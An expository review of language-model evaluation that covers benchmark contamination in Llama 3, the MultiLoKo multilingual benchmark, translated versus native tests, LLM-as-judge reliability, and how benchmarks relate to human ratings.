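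Under the longest-match definition, 54 combinations of model and benchmark showed a significant gain, compared with 33 to 37 under the other three definitions. The table covers the benchmarks where the choice of definition made the most difference. It shows how many of the seven models had a significant gain on each, next to what the Llama team later reported.

| Benchmark | Token-match | Longest-match | Llama 3 405B |
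|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3 | 7 | No usable estimate |
| HumanEval | 5 | 7 | No usable estimate |
| MBPP | 0 | 4 | No usable estimate |
| GSM8K | 0 | 4 | Gain of 1.3 |
| MATH | 0 | 3 | Gain of −0.2 |

The Llama team estimated that contamination raised its GSM8K and MATH scores by almost nothing, but this is only weak evidence that those scores are clean. Singh and colleagues recommend the longest-match method to anyone who runs only one contamination check, and it would have been the better choice here.

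Using the best definition of contamination for each benchmark, they estimated that it raised the largest LLaMA model's scores by 18 points on HumanEval, 25 on BIG-Bench Hard, and at least 10 on MMLU, HellaSwag and PiQA. They concluded that many developers had underestimated contamination because they looked only for long or frequent matches. On PiQA, 34% of questions had matching runs of ten tokens and 68% had matching runs of eight, and scores were also higher on the additional questions. Larger models often gained more from contamination, unless their scores were already too high to improve much.

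### Why the gains are hard to interpret

Contaminated questions may be easier than the others. Common facts and stock phrases appear on many web pages, so questions about them match the training data more often, and a model would do better on them even if it had never seen the test. Singh and colleagues accept that their analysis is correlational, and they warn that searching through poorly chosen definitions of contamination could favour one that flags easy questions.

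The WorldSense results show that the two groups of questions can differ for reasons other than leakage. Llama 3 8B scores no better than guessing on this test, so it can hardly be using leaked answers. Yet its gain is −3.1, which means it scores about four points lower on the contaminated questions than on the clean ones.

The largest gain is on BIG-Bench Hard, and it is also the hardest to believe. Subtracting each model's gain from its overall score gives clean scores of 38.2 for the 8B model, 45.6 for the 70B and 44.9 for the 405B. The 405B scores 85.9 overall, but it would then be no better than the 70B on questions it had not seen. It may depend heavily on leaked material. But the benchmark combines more than twenty reasoning tasks, and the clean 5% may come mostly from a few tasks that are hard for every model. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

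AGIEval has the simpler problem of too few clean questions. The width of its confidence interval suggests that it has roughly 2,500 questions, so the clean 2% amount to about 50. That makes the margin of error on the 405B's clean score around ±14 points, nearly as large as the estimated gain of 16.3.

The choice of threshold adds an upward bias. If leaks had no effect at all, the gain would still move up and down by chance as the threshold changed, and the team would keep the highest value. Requiring statistical significance removes some of these false gains, but every extra threshold is another opportunity for chance to pass the test. Singh and colleagues used a more cautious rule based on

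z = gain / (σ/√N)

where σ is the standard deviation of the results on the full benchmark and N is the number of clean questions. With a σ of 0.5, a five-point gain has a z of 3.2 if 1,000 questions are clean, but only 1.0 if 100 are. Choosing the threshold with the largest z therefore favours one that leaves many clean questions, while the Llama team looked for the largest gain among the significant ones.

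Judging a definition of contamination by the gain it finds is also somewhat circular. If a model was trained on test questions but its score didn't benefit, the method treats the matches as false alarms, so it cannot show that contamination is widespread and harmless. The gains on HellaSwag and PiQA are also hard to interpret because Singh and colleagues scored both tests in the cloze format, where a familiar phrase in the right answer makes that answer more probable even if the question was not in the training data. They doubt that matches on such phrases should count as contamination.

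For these reasons, a gain of 14.3 on HellaSwag does not mean that the 405B model would score 14.3 points lower without the leaks. Finding out would require removing the contaminated text and retraining the model, which Singh and colleagues suggest but consider expensive.

### Experiments with known leaks

Later researchers have run smaller versions of that experiment by deliberately adding test questions to the training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The models solved almost no problems with up to ten copies, but their scores rose sharply at about 100. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero, so the models had memorised solutions without learning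 any mathematics. But models this small cannot solve competition problems anyway, and a larger model might learn something useful from the same text.

In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers inserted benchmark questions early in a training run and found that the effect on scores grew with the number of repetitions and faded as training continued. After a long stretch of fresh data, the effect was still significant for questions that had appeared 144 times and, oddly, for the group with the fewest repetitions, but not for those in between. The researchers suspect that the groups of questions differed to begin with, a problem that also affects comparisons of contaminated and clean questions in Llama 3.

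Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) pose a more serious challenge to the estimated performance gain in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for passages that pose the same problem as a test question in different words, and found at least one for every MBPP problem they checked. Standard filters rely on matching text, and the best of them removed only 6.5% of these duplicates. The Llama team's 8-gram matching would probably miss most of them too.

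Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. The estimated performance gain would then be zero, because scores on the supposedly clean questions are inflated as much as scores on the contaminated ones. On MBPP, exact copies raised accuracy by 17 points on the half the model had seen and by 9 on the other. If the halves started out equal, the score on the whole benchmark is inflated by 13 points, but the estimated gain would be only 4.

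The gain can be too low as well as too high. The size of the effect is less certain, because the model also learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, which may explain part of the improvement. But MuSR scores on unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points when the team cut the duplicates to 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate at which it estimated they occur naturally.

*LeakScale* (2026) measures leakage in a more controlled way. Its test questions ask about invented associations that a model cannot work out by reasoning, so the difference in score between a model that has seen them and one that has not must come from exposure. This cleanly measures how leaks work, but not how much they contribute to an existing model's MMLU score.

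For models whose training data is secret, *ConStat* (2024) instead defines contamination as a high score that does not carry over to other questions. It compares a model's results on a benchmark with its results on reworded questions, new questions of the same kind or another benchmark for the same skill, using other models as a reference. The MuSR result suggests the choice of comparison matters a lot. Olmo 3 improved just as much on questions it had not seen, so new questions of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. A different benchmark might have, since the gains mostly did not carry over to related tests.

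## How a benchmark should be written and scored

Most tests of language models in languages other than English are translations of English tests. MMMLU, for instance, is a translation of MMLU. A Bengali test made this way can contain no questions about Bengal. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) instead has 500 separate questions for each of 31 languages, including English, on topics that matter to that language's speakers.

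To find these topics, the team took passages from the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages in each language. Annotators rated each topic from 1 (local, such as a Swedish singer unknown outside Sweden) to 5 (known everywhere, such as YouTube), and the team dropped topics rated above 3. Native speakers then wrote difficult questions with one short correct answer. Annotators from another company reviewed the questions, and then two more people answered each one. The team discarded a question if either of them thought the original answer was wrong or found the question ambiguous.

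| Design choice | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Separate questions for each language | Translated tests keep their English-speaking content |
| Human translations of the local questions into English | A model may know a fact but fail to produce it in the local language |
| Human translations of the English questions into the other 30 languages | Nobody knows how far a translated test would have misjudged a model |
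| Machine translations of both sets | Many developers use machine translation because it is cheap |
| A public half and a hidden half, with 250 questions per language in each | Developers can tune a model to public questions, or train on them by accident |
| Less visited Wikipedia pages for the hidden half | A model may do well only on popular topics |

When the benchmark came out, developers could get a score on the hidden half only by submitting their model to an outside provider. The models averaged 24% on the public half and 21% on the hidden one. Because the hidden topics are more obscure, a drop of a few points is normal and doesn't mean a model has seen the public questions. Hupkes and Bogoychev acknowledge that even with the questions hidden, a developer could probably raise its score by training more heavily on Wikipedia in many languages.

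### What the first 11 models scored

The team tested four base models with five solved examples in the prompt and seven post-trained models with no examples. After some automatic tidying, an answer counts as correct if it exactly matches an accepted answer. The table shows a selection of results on the public half. The gap is the difference between a model's scores in its best and worst languages, and the last column shows how much better the model did on local questions in the local language than in English.

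| Model | Average score | Gap | Local language minus English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.4 | 34.8 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, base | 34.3 | 39.2 | 6.4 |
| GPT-4o | 34.0 | 48.8 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, post-trained | 27.7 | 40.8 | 4.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.9 | 47.6 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, base | 19.7 | 28.4 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, post-trained | 2.5 | 8.0 | −1.5 |

The top three models are effectively tied, since the margin of error on each average is about three points. Some of the gap between a model's best and worst languages is also due to chance. With 250 questions per language, a model whose true score was 34% in every language would still show a gap of about 12 points. The leading models' gaps are much larger than that, but the difference between Gemini's gap and Llama's could easily be due to chance.

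The gap also depends on how hard the questions are in each language. Tagalog has the second-highest average score, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that its questions are easier. English translations of the questions help separate their difficulty from the models' command of the language. Bengali rises from 26th place to 4th when the models answer its questions in English, which suggests that their command of Bengali is a bigger problem than the difficulty of the questions.

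In most languages, though not in Bengali, the models answered local questions better in the local language than in English, even though their English is generally stronger. They had apparently learned some facts in one language without being able to use them in another. To check this, the team took the questions that a model answered correctly in at least one of the two languages and counted how many it got right in both. Even for the best models, the share was only 46%.

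Hupkes had used this kind of consistency test in earlier work with other co-authors. It also came up in her podcast interview on 16 July 2025. According to Women in AI Research's *All Episodes*, the interview covered how models generalise across tasks and languages and what consistency shows about AI alignment.

### Local questions or translated ones

Using translated English questions instead of local ones would have changed GPT-4o's score by as much as 22 points in a single language. Because some scores rise and others fall, the average changes by only 0.35 points. The ranking of the 11 models stays the same. Hupkes and Bogoychev conclude that translated questions may be good enough for comparing models on average, but not for deciding which languages need work.

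A later study, *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026), is less reassuring about rankings. It tested 29 models on machine-translated MMLU and on seven tests originally written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. The table shows how closely the rankings on four of the native tests matched those on translated MMLU, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the order is identical.

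| Native test | Content | Kendall's τ | Does translated MMLU add information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | Swedish university entrance and medical licensing exams | 0.89 | Yes |
| NRK-Quiz | Norwegian culture, geography and current affairs | 0.85 | Yes |
| DanishCitizenTest | Danish citizenship and residence exams | 0.82 | Weak evidence |
| SwedishFacts | Swedish people and events | 0.51 | No clear evidence |

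The last column comes from a stricter check. Strong models tend to do well on every test, so two rankings can agree even if the tests have little in common. Thellmann and colleagues therefore predicted each native score from the model's size and its reading comprehension in that language, then added its translated MMLU score to see whether the prediction improved. Adding it explained another 13% of the variation between models on Skolprov, but the improvement for SwedishFacts was not statistically significant.

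SwedishFacts is the test most like MultiLoKo, since both ask for short answers about local facts. Yet translation didn't change MultiLoKo's rankings, probably because its local and translated questions both ask for short answers and are based on Wikipedia. MultiLoKo's ranking also averages over many languages, which can hide changes within one of them. Format may explain much of the poor match between SwedishFacts and MMLU, since MMLU is a multiple-choice exam and SwedishFacts is the only native test in the later study without answer options. The Danish test is almost as local, but it is multiple-choice and agrees with MMLU much better.

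Machine translation introduces errors. On MultiLoKo, it lowered every model's average score by 2% to 34% relative to human translation. The most likely reason is that some questions became impossible to answer. The ranking hardly changed, with only three swaps between adjacent models whose scores were too close to separate. But in individual languages the average change across models was as large as 12 points, and scores rose in Russian, Swedish and Urdu.

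### Limits and later scores

MultiLoKo tests only knowledge, and only the kind found on Wikipedia. Languages such as English, Spanish and Portuguese cover many cultures, and the team did not balance the questions among those cultures. The team still found occasional mistakes after the quality checks, and expects more in the languages that neither author can read.

Newer models do better on MultiLoKo, but their scores are still far from perfect. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives results for three base models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, each tested with five solved examples in the prompt. They score 38.7, 42.2 and 51.1 on MultiLoKo, but 87.9, 88.8 and 90.3 on MMMLU. The gap between the lowest and highest scores is therefore about 12 points on MultiLoKo's local questions, but less than three on MMMLU, a translated exam.

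*Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) reports 65.2 for GPT-5 and 60.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores cover only the questions originally in English, so they are not comparable with the averages above. Combining translations of a question into up to five languages raised the scores of all five models tested by 1 to 6 points.

### Exact match and LLM judges

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 4.8% on MultiLoKo's English questions because the scoring code could not read the format of its answers, so its 24-point advantage in local languages is meaningless. Post-trained models often answer in a full sentence or decline to answer, which partly explains why they score below their base versions.

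One alternative is an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether each answer is right. Hupkes and Bogoychev considered using judges but found that exact match gave the clearest and least biased signal. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), with Hupkes as last author, had already compared both methods with human grading.

*Judging the Judges* tested 11 language models as judges of other models' answers. Nine models answered the same 400 questions from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, and the judges graded their answers against a list of correct ones. The paper also tested two simple grading rules. Exact match requires the whole answer to be identical to a correct one, while "contains" only requires a correct answer to appear somewhere in the text. The task is deliberately easy to grade. Individual human graders agreed with the majority 98.5% of the time, so when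 a judge disagrees with people, the judge is probably at fault.

Raw percentage agreement is a poor way to compare judges. Suppose a model gets 90% of its answers right, and a useless judge marks everything correct. The judge agrees with the human grader on 90% of answers but gives the model a score of 100. Scott's π corrects for this:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

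Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if both marked answers "correct" at random, at the average of their actual rates. In the example, the human marks 90% of answers correct and the judge marks 100%, so the average is 95%. Chance agreement is then 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and π is about −0.05, which means the graders agree slightly less than they would by chance.

The real judges show the same problem. Llama 3 8B agreed with humans on more than 80% of answers, but its π was only about 0.6. It scored the smallest Llama 2 base model at 76.0, while Llama 3 70B, one of the best judges, scored the same answers at 64.3. Some judges with more than 90% agreement still gave scores over 10 points from the human score.

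The three best judges, GPT-4 Turbo and the 70B versions of Llama 3 and 3.1, had a π of 0.87 or 0.88, compared with 0.96 for humans. Even the scores they gave differed from human scores by up to five points. An ordinary confidence interval does not account for this error.

Most judge models were too lenient when unsure. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of the incomplete ones. Some weaker judges accepted "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to a trivia question.

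Ranking the models was much easier than scoring them. The "contains" rule had a π of only 0.64, yet its ranking of the nine models correlated at 0.99 with the human ranking, about as good as GPT-4 Turbo's. A judge that scores every model too low or too high by the same amount can still rank them correctly. But these nine models differ widely in ability, so the result is weaker evidence about models with similar scores.

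Judges usually have harder tasks than marking trivia, such as choosing the better of two long responses. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested 12 judges on this task in seven languages. Human annotators had already compared 2,205 pairs of responses, choosing the better one or a tie on each of five criteria: relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality.

The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human choice 68.8% of the time. A baseline that always gave the most common human verdict would have matched it 66.0% of the time, largely because annotators saw no difference in safety in 95% of pairs. That comparison understates the judges' usefulness, since nine of the 12 clearly beat the baseline on a measure that gives the three possible verdicts equal weight.

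Using several judges did not solve the problem, because they made many of the same mistakes. The best five agreed with one another more than with people, and in 9% of cases they unanimously chose a verdict the annotators had rejected. A majority vote among them did slightly worse than Gemini alone. On average, the judges also favoured the response shown first, and most favoured longer responses more than people did.

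A model judge's explanation does not show whether its choice is right. When a verdict was wrong, human readers could usually tell from the explanation which response the judge had preferred, so the explanation supported the mistake. However, Mikhailov and colleagues had only one annotator label each pair, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be reasonable differences of opinion. The judges also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

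### Benchmarks and human preference

If people's opinions are the real standard, benchmarks should predict them. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025), which Hupkes co-authored, compares 160 benchmark scores with the opinions of about 2,100 paid annotators. The annotators judged conversations with four post-trained Llama 2 models against conversations with GPT-3.5.

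Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the human ratings. The main exceptions were safety and prompts designed to provoke dishonest or harmful answers, where models with higher benchmark scores tended to get lower ratings. Scores were also poor predictors of how well people rated help with language or answers to open questions. OpenBookQA and SiQA were among the benchmarks that correlated least with the ratings.

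But four models are too few to support much of this. They differ mainly in size, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, so any two measures that improve with size will correlate, even if they have nothing else in common.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found three underlying dimensions in the correlations, but three is the maximum possible with four models. They then predicted each model's human ratings fairly accurately from the other three models' results, but they warn against reading too much into this because the sample is so small.

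Human ratings can mislead as well. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a high score on LMArena, a public site where people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download later ranked much lower. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and Meta replied that it experiments with many custom versions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions.
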